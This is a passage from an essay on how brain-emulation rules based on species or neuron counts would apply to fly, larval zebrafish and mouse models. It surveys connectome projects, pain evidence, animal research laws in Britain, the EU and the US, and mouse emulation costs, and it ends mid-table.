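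Whether anyone has already crossed a line depends on the rule. A licence requirement for "any emulation of a fruit fly brain" would arguably have applied to Shiu's model in 2024. The model contains about 91% of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons, just above the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require for "whole brain". However, it leaves out the nerve cord and may not have enough biological detail to count as an emulation. Although the model doesn't qualify as a sentience candidate, Birch's clear-pathway ban might also have applied because Shiu's team modelled the neurons individually.

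Whether someone broke Metzinger's ban would depend on what they believed. Andregg has said publicly that his company takes the possibility of experience seriously, which comes close to admitting a known risk. Mineault (2026) states flatly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that virtual fly brains are not conscious. A hobbyist who agreed with him would not knowingly be risking anything by running one of the copies that spread online after the release of a male fly's wiring map in September 2026.

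The fly model mainly lacks learning and internal state. Researchers could add both to the same 127,400 neurons, and if the additions worked, the model might show judgement bias or learn across a time gap. That would bring it much closer to meeting Birch's condition, but its status under a rule based on species or neuron count would not change.

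## Larval zebrafish: the first vertebrate

The first emulated vertebrate will probably be a larval zebrafish about six days old and 4 millimetres long. Researchers can already record activity across most of its brain, and they are partway through mapping its wiring. A ban on vertebrate emulation would therefore apply first to this larva, well before anyone emulates a mouse. The larva's capacity to suffer is much less certain than an adult fish's.

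### A brain that researchers can see into

The larva is transparent, so a microscope can image its whole brain without surgery. Until about day 15 it absorbs oxygen through its skin, so experimenters can hold its head still in agarose, a clear jelly, and record for hours. They don't need to paralyse or anaesthetise it, and they leave its tail free to show where it is trying to swim. Ordinary larvae darken within a week or two, which is one reason researchers use such young animals.

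By 2013 researchers could record about 80,000 neurons at once in a larval zebrafish, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 80–90% of the brain. No other vertebrate brain has been recorded nearly as completely. But the recordings capture only about one frame per second, and the fastest neurons fire roughly a hundred times faster. A newer method that images voltage directly takes over 200 frames per second, but it covers only a quarter to a third of the neurons, and its developers have shown data from a single fish. Perturbation tests are also difficult because researchers can usually stimulate a region of the brain but not one chosen neuron.

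### Wiring maps that still need correcting

Mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, from preparing the tissue to correcting the tracing. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a larva with 100,000 neurons would cost about $10 million, roughly twice as much as the first map of a 300-neuron worm.

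Nobody has finished a zebrafish map. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes Fish1, a map made from a 7-day-old larva. It contains at least 116,000 neurons and about 30 million synapses, and the team used fluorescent labels to identify some 41,000 of the neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. But the automatic tracing did not produce a single complete neuron. In an average brain region, the software could trace fewer than 2% of synapses back along the sending axon to a cell body, so the map shows where the synapses are but rarely which neuron sends the signal. People can correct the tracing by hand in 10 minutes to an hour per cell, but 116,000 neurons would take one person roughly 10 to 60 years of full-time work. Harvard has put the data online so that outside researchers can help.

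The other leading map matters more for emulation because it comes from a fish whose brain activity the team had already recorded. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a 6-day-old larva with about 140,000 neurons, which Janelia mapped with Harvard and Google. The team has budgeted about 35 person-years for proofreading and has not finished. Laboratories can request the current draft but may not submit papers based on it before December 2027. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the team can now look up both the recorded activity and the connections of a majority of the neurons.

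The new count lowers the share of this fish's neurons that the activity recording covers. The recording includes 71,721 neurons, which is about 70% of a 100,000-neuron brain but only about half of 140,000. Part of the difference between the totals may come from what each project counts as a neuron. Even so, someone would have to decide which total to use before applying a rule that covers only models with 90% of an animal's neurons.

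### Models of the larval brain

The most direct use of wiring so far is a model of eye movement. When a fish shifts its gaze, its brainstem receives a brief signal for how fast the eye should move. To hold the eye at its new angle, a circuit has to add up that signal and keep firing at a matching level, which amounts to integrating velocity to get position. Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from a piece of brainstem that makes up 2–3% of the brain. They set the strength of each connection by dividing its synapse count by the total number of synapses the receiving neuron gets:

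w_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The team used earlier physiological studies to determine which groups of neurons excite and which inhibit. The rest of the model is very simple, since each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of its inputs. The team then compared the model with recordings from 20 other fish. For each group of neurons, it correctly predicted how strongly firing varied with eye position. One animal's wiring was enough to predict activity in others, at least in this circuit.

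Liu, Loring and Zunino (2025) started from behaviour instead in *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*. Their simZFish reproduces the optomotor response, a reflex that makes a fish swim along with a moving background so that a current doesn't carry it away. It has a jointed virtual body in simulated water, with two cameras for eyes. Its "brain", between the retina and the spinal cord, has just 36 units, each standing for a population of similar neurons. Some respond to particular combinations of motion across the two eyes and pass their activity to command units, which control swimming strength and turning. The drive to swim builds up, with some random noise, until it crosses a threshold and the fish makes one short swim. The odds of it going forward, left or right depend on the command units.

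This small circuit produced much the same mix of swims and turns as real larvae. It also predicted types of neural response that nobody had described, which the team then found in living fish. According to Duke's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection*, a robot version swam up a Swiss river. As with the virtual fly, lifelike movement required very little of the animal's brain.

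*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) covers far more neurons but doesn't attempt to copy their mechanism. It provides two hours of recordings from the Fire&Wire larva, made while the larva watched nine kinds of visual display. A competing model receives either 4 or 256 frames of activity and must predict the next 32, about half a minute, for all 71,721 neurons. Its score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and recorded activity.

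Most models beat a baseline that assumed each neuron would stay at its recent average. A second baseline predicted each neuron's usual response to whatever the fish was seeing. When models were given only four frames, just 53 of 120 runs beat that second baseline at the end of the half-minute. Models that treated every neuron in isolation often did about as well as models that combined information across neurons. That is a poor sign for emulation, which depends on getting the interactions between neurons right. Errors were also larger in the pallium, a region that probably supports learning and memory.

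Scores are improving with less computing now that AI systems design the models. *Aster* (2026) reports that one such system matched the best human-designed model at predicting a single frame ahead, with 190 times less computing. But a model can score better without copying the brain more accurately. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this on simZFish, whose true wiring they knew. They had an AI search write and refine programs that predicted the activity of the 36 units. The best program easily beat standard forecasting methods on familiar stimuli, but it failed on a new stimulus, and its internal connections were wrong. When the researchers gave the search a list of which connections existed, but not their strength or whether they were excitatory, it produced a program that recovered both and coped with the new stimulus.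 The first program was a simulation in the 2008 roadmap's terms, and the second came close to being an emulation. A finished wiring map of the real fish would allow the same step for a whole vertebrate brain.

### Whether a larva can suffer

A six-day-old zebrafish has roughly 1% of the neurons it will have as an adult, so the evidence that makes adult fish candidates for sentience doesn't automatically apply to it.

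Larvae react to harmful chemicals. Lopez-Luna and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion in analgesic drugs in zebrafish*, put five-day-old larvae in dilute acid and tracked how much they swam. Acetic acid at 0.1% or 0.25% made them less active, and adding aspirin, lidocaine or morphine to the water prevented this at the 0.1% dose. A much weaker dose, or citric acid, made them swim more, so activity alone is an ambiguous sign of distress.

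In *Modeling nociception in zebrafish*, Curtright and colleagues (2015) let larvae choose between temperatures. Larvae usually avoid water cooler than the water they grew up in, but after exposure to the irritant in mustard oil they moved to the cooler side. Known painkillers weakened their aversions to temperature. The reversal is better evidence than a flinch, because the same water attracted or repelled the animal depending on its condition. Zanichelli and colleagues add that larvae learn to avoid places associated with electric shock. Chen's fish also showed "futility-induced passivity", in which a larva stops trying to swim when swimming gets it nowhere.

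Sceptics about fish pain accept most such results but dispute what they mean. In *Can fish really feel pain?* (2014), James Rose and colleagues argue that researchers keep mistaking nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, for the feeling of pain. This objection applies to the painkiller experiments because lidocaine stops nerves from carrying signals, so it would abolish a response whether or not the fish felt pain. Brian Key goes further in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), arguing that pain requires the layered structure and particular circuits of a mammal-like cortex, and that fish of any age lack them.

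Critics of Key reply that birds have no mammal-style cortex either, and few people conclude that birds feel nothing. Some neuroscientists, such as Björn Merker, place the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, which a larval fish has. The new wiring maps add anatomical evidence. Petkova and colleagues traced connections from a cluster of cells they consider analogous to the mammalian periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in responses to threat and pain. A conference abstract, *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra-regions*, reports long-range loops between the larva's pallium and a deeper region, and suggests they may correspond to the mammalian loops between thalamus and cortex. Neither finding would satisfy Key, who asks for more than a loop, but both make it harder to say that the larval brain has nothing comparable to these mammalian structures.

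A disputed theory of the cortex can't rule out a realistic possibility of sentience in adult fish. The behavioural evidence is weaker for larvae. The temperature experiment comes closest to the trade-offs that made bees candidates for sentience, but the larvae did not have to give up a reward to escape something harmful. Birch's call for more research on larvae is reasonable for now, but an experiment that tested this trade-off could change that verdict.

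All nine ZAPBench conditions were visual and none involved injury, so researchers could not use the recordings to check whether an emulated larva responds to harm as a living one does. But the Fire&Wire map includes the fish's sensory organs, so a future emulation might well have the pathways for such a response.

### What a ban on vertebrate emulations would stop

Read literally, a rule of "no vertebrate emulations" would not prohibit anything that exists today. The eye-movement model covers a small part of the brain, simZFish reduces most of it to 36 units, and the ZAPBench forecasting models don't copy the brain's mechanism. A looser definition, covering any brain model in a vertebrate's body, would include simZFish and the virtual zebrafish Schrafft describes in *Embodied AI*, which its makers say swims against a current purely by pursuing its own goal. Neither has enough of a fish's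 brain to be a serious welfare concern.

The first important project the ban would stop is a model of the whole larval brain, built from the Fire&Wire map and recordings. The larva is the only vertebrate in which researchers can measure both structure and activity across most of the brain, so the ban would force them to work out the rules for mouse emulations using evidence from worms and flies.

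It would also, oddly, let laboratories go on emulating adult flies, which Birch counts as sentience candidates, but not larval fish, whose status he leaves open. The larva shares a basic brain plan with every animal that people are confident can suffer, so someone who gives more weight to kinship might defend that order. But that is a reason to watch the larva closely, which a licence could ensure by requiring developers to report any learned avoidance and to justify every experiment that feeds the model harmful stimuli.

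If legislators want a ban, limiting it to adult vertebrates would fit the evidence better. An inspector could easily check the age, because the laboratory knows how old the fish was when its brain was preserved, and the emulation will not mature unless someone programs it to. Choosing the cut-off age is harder, because a larva's brain changes substantially within days and European law already protects fish larvae once they can feed themselves, at about five days.

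A ban on emulating adult vertebrates might also apply before the mouse stage. *Danionella cerebrum* is a tiny fish with no bone over its brain, so researchers can image single cells throughout the adult brain without surgery (Bahramani, 2026, *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe*). Janelia is building a research programme around it. The species is not among the planned stages, so a rule that listed only zebrafish and mice would not cover it.

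## Which animals research law protects, and what its lines would do to emulation

Animal research laws have divided species into protected and unprotected for decades, and laboratories and inspectors already work with these lists. None of the laws applies to software, but a legislator who wanted a species tripwire could borrow one of their lists. The British, European and American lists differ enough that the choice could decide whether a mouse emulation needed permission.

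### What counts as an animal

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and any living cephalopod, such as an octopus or squid. Protection begins two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation for mammals, birds and reptiles, and when fish and amphibians become capable of feeding themselves. According to *Use of animals in bioscience research*, published by the national research funder UKRI, research that may cause a protected animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm legally requires three Home Office licences: one for the premises, one for the project and one for the person doing the work.

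The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers almost the same animals: live non-human vertebrates, including "independently feeding larval forms" and mammalian foetuses in the last third of development, plus live cephalopods. It regulates any scientific use that may hurt such an animal at least as much as a properly inserted needle, and it places extra restrictions on the use of primates.

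The main American statute, the Animal Welfare Act, is much narrower. GovInfo's text of the Act defines an animal as any "live or dead" dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, or any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determines is used for research or exhibition, or as a pet. This leaves out fish and all invertebrates, and the definition also excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research. The Congressional Research Service's *Animal Use in Federal Biomedical Research* (2023) estimates that rats and mice make up 95% of laboratory animals, so the Act leaves out nearly all laboratory animals.

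A second American regime, the Public Health Service Policy, fills much of that gap. It covers "any live, vertebrate animal" in research, including fish and mice, but it binds only institutions that take money from certain federal agencies, the largest of which is the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements*, before work on live vertebrates begins, an institution must have an approved animal welfare plan and its own animal care committee must approve the project. A company that pays for its own mouse research can fall outside both regimes.

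The longest list is in Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which covers all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopods, and all decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, prawns and their relatives). The government added the two invertebrate groups to the bill after a 2021 London School of Economics review led by Birch found strong evidence that they are sentient. But the Act puts no duties on laboratories. It set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether government policies take proper account of animals' welfare, and ministers must answer each report in Parliament within three months.

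### When a fish larva becomes an animal

The British Act and the European directive both protect fish larvae once they feed independently, but neither gives a number of days. Norecopa, a Norwegian body that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, notes in *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* that laboratories commonly use day 5 after fertilisation for zebrafish.

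The two wordings differ slightly, because the British Act requires only that a larva be *capable* of feeding itself. A young zebrafish lives off its yolk at first, and one study found that delaying its first meal until day 8 did not affect survival or growth. A literal reader of the directive could therefore argue that an unfed six-day-old is not yet "independently feeding", an argument the day-5 convention avoids.

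Under the American policy, protection starts at hatching. NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) says zebrafish typically hatch at three days, but it prefers to tie the rule to hatching itself rather than to a fixed date (OLAW 2021). According to *Hatching Fish* (2016), officials arrived at day 3 by comparing fish with hatching birds, whereas zebrafish researchers had traditionally used day 7.

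Both numbers remain in NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish* (2026), which NIH revised in August for its own laboratories. Staff must count every zebrafish more than three days old as an animal. But the guidelines state that before day 7 a larva has not developed the circuitry needed to experience pain, citing research on how the pallium grows and when young fish begin to learn. Staff may kill larvae three to seven days old with bleach alone. From day 8 to day 15, they must first chill or anaesthetise the fish, then use a second method to make sure it is dead. The reaction of five-day-old larvae to dilute acid makes NIH's statement about pain less certain than the guidelines suggest, though it does not refute it.

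The six-day-old larva used for the Fire&Wire map was therefore old enough for protection under all three sets of rules, although according to NIH it could not feel pain. A four-day-old larva would usually be too young for protection under the European rules but old enough under the American ones.

### Why the laws stop short of software

The British research Act, the directive and the Public Health Service Policy all apply only to "living" or "live" animals. Under the British Act, an animal remains alive until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. Technicians have to slice up a brain to map it, so the Act's protection always ends before anyone can build the emulation. British law also defines a vertebrate as an animal belonging to the sub-phylum Vertebrata, a group based on evolutionary descent, so a computer program would not qualify even if a court could somehow call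 it alive.

The Animal Welfare Act would be hard to apply to an emulation, although it looks more promising because its definition of "animal" has included dead animals since 1970. The definition is limited to warm-blooded animals, which would be hard to stretch to a program, and the Act counts an institution as a research facility only if it uses or intends to use live animals.

These laws do cover the animals that researchers emulate. In Britain or the European Union, a laboratory that records brain activity from a feeding larva needs permission if the experiment might hurt it. The EU directive does not treat killing an animal solely for its tissue as a procedure, though it regulates how laboratories breed and kill such animals. A team that only wants a wiring map may therefore face lighter rules than one that also records from the living brain, even though the recordings would improve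 the emulation and perhaps make it more likely to be sentient.

British ministers probably could not close the gap without a new Act of Parliament. Both British Acts let them add invertebrates by order or regulation, but the law defines an invertebrate as any *animal* that is not a vertebrate. That includes fruit flies but probably not a program. In the United States, NIH may have more freedom to widen its own policy, but it is doubtful whether the policy could cover software, because it rests on a statute about animals.

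An amendment might define "protected animal" to include a running computer model built to reproduce the brain processes of a protected animal or a human. Its drafters would still need to decide how complete and accurate the model must be. They would also need to replace feeding as the test for whether larvae are protected, since an emulated fish does not eat. They could use the age of the original fish when technicians preserved its brain.

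The needle standard is harder to translate, because nobody knows which input to an emulated mouse would feel as bad as a needle. The directive suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it also counts as a procedure any action liable to cause an animal to be born or hatched in a condition that involves that much suffering, or to create a genetically modified line in such a condition. By analogy, a regulator could treat starting an emulation that might suffer as a procedure, and require approval before the first run. The directive also still applies when painkillers work. If an emulation law copied that clause, a team could not escape review by disabling its model's pain pathways.

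### The lists applied to the six stages

The table assumes that a legislature extended each law to emulations without changing the law's list of animals. "Yes" means the law would cover an emulation of that species.

| Stage | UK research Act 1986 | EU directive 2010 | US Animal Welfare Act | US Public Health Service Policy | UK Sentience Act 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No | No | No | No | No |
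| Fruit fly, adult | No | No | No | No | No |
| Zebrafish larva, 6 days | Yes, by convention from day 5 | Yes, by convention from day 5 | No: cold-blooded | Yes, from hatching, if federally funded | Yes: no age limit given |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | No, if bred for research | Yes, if federally funded | Yes |
| Monkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if federally funded | Yes |
| Human | No: "other than man" | No: "non-human" | No | No | No |

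None of the research laws protects flies, although Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates. British research law excludes insects, but some other British laws include them. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) shows that the Zoo Licensing Act 1981 covers insects and that the rules on veterinary medicines cover bees.

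Four of the five lists would first apply at the larval zebrafish. The exception is the Animal Welfare Act, under which a team could emulate a worm, a fly, a fish and a laboratory mouse without triggering it. By then the mouse emulation might have attracted funding for a human one, and the project would be much harder to stop. Among mice, the Act excludes only those of the genus *Mus* that are bred for research. The Department of Agriculture confirmed in *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004) that it would continue to regulate other rats and mice. The Act would therefore cover an emulated deer mouse, which belongs to a different genus, but not an emulated laboratory mouse.

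The drafting error in the last row would be the most serious. If Parliament extended the 1986 definition to emulations but kept the words "other than man", a laboratory would need a licence to run an emulated mouse or monkey but not an emulated human. The exception does no harm in ordinary research because other laws protect human subjects, but those laws were written for living people, and a court might not apply them to a program. A legislator who borrowed the British list would have to delete the exception or write a separate rule for human emulations.

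These lists are better than a list of the planned stages in one respect, because they protect vertebrates as a group and so would also cover the tiny fish *Danionella*.

### How the lines have moved

The 1986 Act originally protected only vertebrates. The government added the common octopus in 1993 after considering evidence about its nervous system and its potential to feel pain, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*. It added all other cephalopods in 2013, after the directive had included them. The directive did so because of scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain and distress, according to a European Parliament summary.

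The British change came through *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*, which extended protection to squid but reduced it for foetal mammals. The original *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protected mammals from halfway through gestation. The regulations moved this to two-thirds, matching the directive, so a mouse foetus lost several days of protection.

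In the United States, NIH proposed guidance on octopuses and other cephalopods in 2023 and closed the consultation that December, but OLAW still lists the final text as pending. In a letter of 1 September 2026, Senators Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse note that Congress has since encouraged NIH to include cephalopods in its definition of an animal (Senator Booker's office, 2026). They add that even the proposed guidance omits protections that vertebrates receive, such as monitoring after a project's approval.

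The law can recognise an animal as sentient without giving it much protection, as the UK has done with crabs. *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*, by campaigners at Surge, quotes the animal welfare minister's assurance in its title. Four years after the Sentience Act, crabs remain outside the 1986 Act, so a British researcher may perform painful experiments on them without a licence or an ethical review. *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026) sets out the Home Office's plan, which begins with voluntary, industry-led standards. Ministers would consider adding decapods to the 1986 Act only later. The Animal Sentience Committee calls such differences between laws scientifically unjustifiable and wants every animal law to use the 2022 definition (Meredith and Hawkins, 2026), but it gave this opinion in a form that does not oblige the government to respond.

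Science had even less to do with the American exclusion of mice. Regulations had left out rats, mice and birds for years when the Department of Agriculture agreed, in a settlement with an animal welfare foundation, to begin including them. Leary (2017), writing for the American Anti-Vivisection Society, recounts that a research industry group failed to get the settlement dismissed in September 2001. Eight months later, Congress wrote the exclusion into the statute as part of a farm bill. The same bill ordered a study of what it would cost breeders and laboratories to protect these animals, so Congress excluded them before it had the estimate.

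### What a borrowed list would get right and wrong

The case for using such a list is mostly practical. As with any species tripwire, a team can find out whether it needs permission before it starts, without anyone having to agree on a theory of consciousness or measure anything inside the model. Legislators, at least in Europe, have already accepted that a mouse deserves some protection, and would only have to accept that an emulated mouse might deserve it too.

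Listing whole groups also guards against a bias in the evidence. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs far more than shrimps, so the evidence that shrimps are sentient is thinner. The 2021 review advised the government against protecting only the well-studied animals, because the others might lack evidence only because they have been studied less. The same reasoning supports covering all emulated vertebrates, including species that nobody has tested for signs of pain.

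However, the lists reflect the cost of protection as well as the evidence. The Animal Sentience Committee concedes that human interests, mainly economic ones, will inevitably influence how far protection extends. If an emulation law simply referred to an animal research law, it would adopt every past compromise in it. It would leave out fly emulations until Parliament was willing to regulate every laboratory that keeps fruit flies.

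An independent list could avoid this. So few people work on brain emulation that requiring a licence for an emulated fly would be a very small burden compared with requiring one for every living fly in research. The objection is that the rule would look absurd when anyone may lawfully pull the wings off a real fly. Consistency is one of Birch's four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate, and the rule would be hard to justify on that test. It would be easier to defend if fly emulations could run in millions of copies, or much faster than a living fly. Otherwise, it would be more consistent to protect real flies as well.

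A species list also relies on biological traits such as warm blood, hatching and independent feeding, which are useful to a regulator because in living animals they accompany a certain kind or stage of nervous system. An emulation has none of these traits, and its species name describes only the source of its data, however accurate the copy is. A regulator can use the list as a first filter to decide which projects to examine, but cannot tell from it which of them have produced something that might suffer.

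Another weakness is that the lists change slowly. The British Act took 27 years to go from covering no invertebrates to covering all cephalopods, and none of the reforms for octopuses or crabs would change any stage in the table. Birch's run-ahead principle calls for rules that anticipate the technology, but these lists have usually lagged behind the evidence.

Listing the right species would not stop much work by itself, because most of these laws license harm rather than forbid it. The directive allows experiments for basic research, a purpose that almost any emulation project could claim. It prohibits severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, but a safeguard clause permits exceptions. It also requires researchers to prefer, among methods likely to give satisfactory results, those that use the animals least able to suffer, which might push an emulation team from the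 mouse to the fish or the fly. The Animal Welfare Act is weaker still, because it gives the Department of Agriculture no power to regulate the design of research or to interrupt it. Supporters of Metzinger's moratorium could borrow the species from these laws but would have to write the prohibition separately.

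## The mouse: the first mammal

As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a mouse brain or has the data to do so. Researchers have mapped the wiring of about 0.2% of one mouse's brain and built detailed models of some regions, the largest of which covers the whole cortex. But a rule against artificial sentience would be easier to defend for the mouse than for any earlier stage, because few people doubt that mice can suffer.

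### From one cubic millimetre to ten

In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, said that brain scientists should not bother asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. According to the Science Museum, a team of more than 150 researchers came close to producing both in 2025, after seven years of work.

The MICrONS project showed a mouse short video clips while a microscope recorded about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. The team then sliced and photographed the same tissue, a cube containing about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses among them. Andreas Tolias, a project leader, told Princeton University (2025) that the data were unique because a single experiment had captured both structure and function. The tracing is far from finished. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected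 just over 1,700 axons.

Two American projects are each trying to map ten cubic millimetres of the mouse brain, or 2–3% of it. One, led by Harvard, is mapping the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Changes in federal funding in 2025 seem to have hurt the project, but work continues. The other, at the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, is mapping a loop that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. It uses two 91-beam electron microscopes and should take five years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

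### The falling price of a complete map

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, because a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The whole job might take 17 years. Schons thought brain emulation absurd when he read those figures. He now believes that a team could map the brain in about five years for $100 million, thanks to three advances:

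- Expansion microscopy can swell tissue to 20 times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can do the work of electron microscopes.
- E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which helps software to recognise two fragments of the same cell. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling in a single colour.
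- Google's PATHFINDER software has learned from thousands of corrected neurons what a real one looks like, and rejects implausible joins between fragments. It reduces human correction about 80-fold.

An 80-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's correction bill to roughly $90–260 million. That fits better with a second estimate in the same essay, of low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse map if correction becomes almost fully automatic. Nobody has yet used any of these methods to trace every neuron in a mouse brain.

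The map is only part of the expense. Schons puts the first convincing mouse emulation at about $1 billion, but says the true cost could easily be ten times higher.

### The largest mouse models

For years the most detailed mouse models covered only small pieces of the brain. One from the Allen Institute represents a column of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 of them have realistic shapes, and the rest are point neurons.

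In November 2025 the institute and Japanese colleagues presented a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Each neuron is divided into hundreds of compartments. Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The Allen Institute called the model a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex", but Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire (2025) that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The model's connections cannot change with experience, it has no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits), and its sensory input is crude. Its wiring comes from general databases of cell types and connections, since nobody has mapped all the synapses of a mouse cortex.

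A model's size is a poor guide to how close it is to an emulation. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as in a human brain, on a Chinese supercomputer. They derived the wiring from MRI scans, which are much too coarse to show a synapse. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses by a fixed procedure whenever it needs them, but a team with a real wiring map would have to store it.

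Simulating a whole mouse brain would not require a supercomputer if the model used simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model with point neurons or five-compartment neurons would need about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (100 trillion arithmetic operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip is fast enough but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips for memory alone. Schons gives higher estimates of 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s and about 20 chips. More detailed neurons need far more computing power. According to Feng and colleagues, the Fugaku model ran at about 7.3 petaFLOP/s, so running it in real time would take roughly 230 petaFLOP/s, even though it includes only an eighth of the brain's neurons.

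### Why recording the whole brain may never be possible

Light scattering prevents microscopes from imaging most of a living mouse's brain, and electrodes record too few cells to make up for this. Even near the surface of the cortex, the widest recordings take only two frames a second. Zanichelli and colleagues mention "neural dust", tiny sensors spread through the tissue, as a possible solution, but it remains speculative. Chemical signals are even harder to follow, as researchers have sensors for only a few of the 500 to 850 known peptides in the mouse brain.

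Researchers therefore combine data from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, for example, inserted probes 547 times into 115 mice to sample 267 brain areas during one task. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic for the same reason. An emulated mouse would probably be a composite, without the memories of any real mouse.

### Timelines

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is much more optimistic. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Gizmodo called the timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly", given that researchers had needed nine years to map part of the mouse's visual system.

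Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, or possibly the 2040s, but only if somebody first successfully emulates a brain of under a million neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years. The American programme that funds the ten-cubic-millimetre maps aims to have only the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033.

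Eon could still run 70 million point neurons by 2028, since the hardware exists. But it would have to guess most of the connections, so the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. A regulator might then face a product that its makers called a mouse, though most neuroscientists would disagree.

### Why the line might fall at the mouse

People who disagree about whether fish are sentient mostly agree that mice are. A mouse has both the mammal-like cortex that Brian Key finds missing in fish and the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, that Björn Merker considers the basis of consciousness. Its cortex, thalamus and brainstem follow the same general plan as ours. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist, goes further and calls the mouse brain a miniature human one in Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Zanichelli and colleagues disagree,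 pointing out that humans rely far more on vision and that a mouse would count as legally blind. But this difference in perception is hardly a reason to think that a mouse cannot suffer.

The behavioural evidence is also strong. Mice remember unpleasant experiences, nurse and retrieve their young, and differ in anxiety even when genetically identical. Experimenters have used light to switch on the cells that store a frightening memory, and found activity much like that of natural recall. Researchers also test painkillers and anxiety treatments on mice, which would make little sense if a mouse's pain and fear had nothing in common with ours.

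Some philosophers hold that experience requires thoughts about one's own mental states, which a mouse may not have. That is a minority view, and it would also deny experience to human babies unless its defenders credited babies with such thoughts. Opponents of a rule on emulated mice therefore have one main argument left, that software cannot feel, whereas with the fly they could also doubt that the animal itself feels.

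The mouse also has practical advantages as a tripwire. European law already protects living mice, and rules triggered by a mouse emulation would take effect before any rush of investment in human emulation. But those rules would also burden medical research, which uses mice more than any other animal.

### When does a model become a mouse?

A team will probably emulate a mouse brain region by region, as the Allen Institute plans to do. If a licence covers "a mouse emulation", its drafters must decide which addition turns a model of mouse tissue into a model of a mouse. They could look at what share of the neurons is modelled, whether the model includes a brainstem, or how it behaves in a body.

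A rule could use a *share of neurons*, which looks the easiest measure to check, and borrow the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" model. A team could stay far below that threshold by leaving out only the cerebellum, which holds about 52 million of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons. A model of everything else would reach only about 26%. The cerebellum mainly helps to coordinate movement, and people born without one are conscious, though they move and speak with difficulty.

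A model could pass a threshold of 90% of the mouse brain's neurons without a thalamus, hippocampus or brainstem. The neocortex has about 8.6 million neurons and the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, about 7.2 million. Together with the cerebellum, they contain about 97% of the total. The total also depends on age. A four-week-old mouse has about 57 million neurons and a 15-week-old about 69 million, so a complete copy of the younger brain would fall below 90% if the rule used the adult figure.

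Legislators could exclude the cerebellum from the count and lower the threshold. The cortex would then make up nearly half of what is left, but the brainstem would still be too small to affect the result much, however important it is for sentience.

The second option is to start at the *brainstem*, a test that Birch has proposed for lab-grown brain tissue. The brainstem controls waking and sleep, and damage to its upper part can leave a person in a coma even when the cortex is intact. In Merker's view, adding a brainstem would supply the basis of consciousness. People who locate consciousness in the cortex could accept the same trigger, because a living cortex depends on the brainstem to stay awake.

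| Model of a mouse brain | Neurons | Share of total | 90% rule applies? | Brainstem rule applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column of visual cortex (exists) | 230,000 | 0.3% | No | No |
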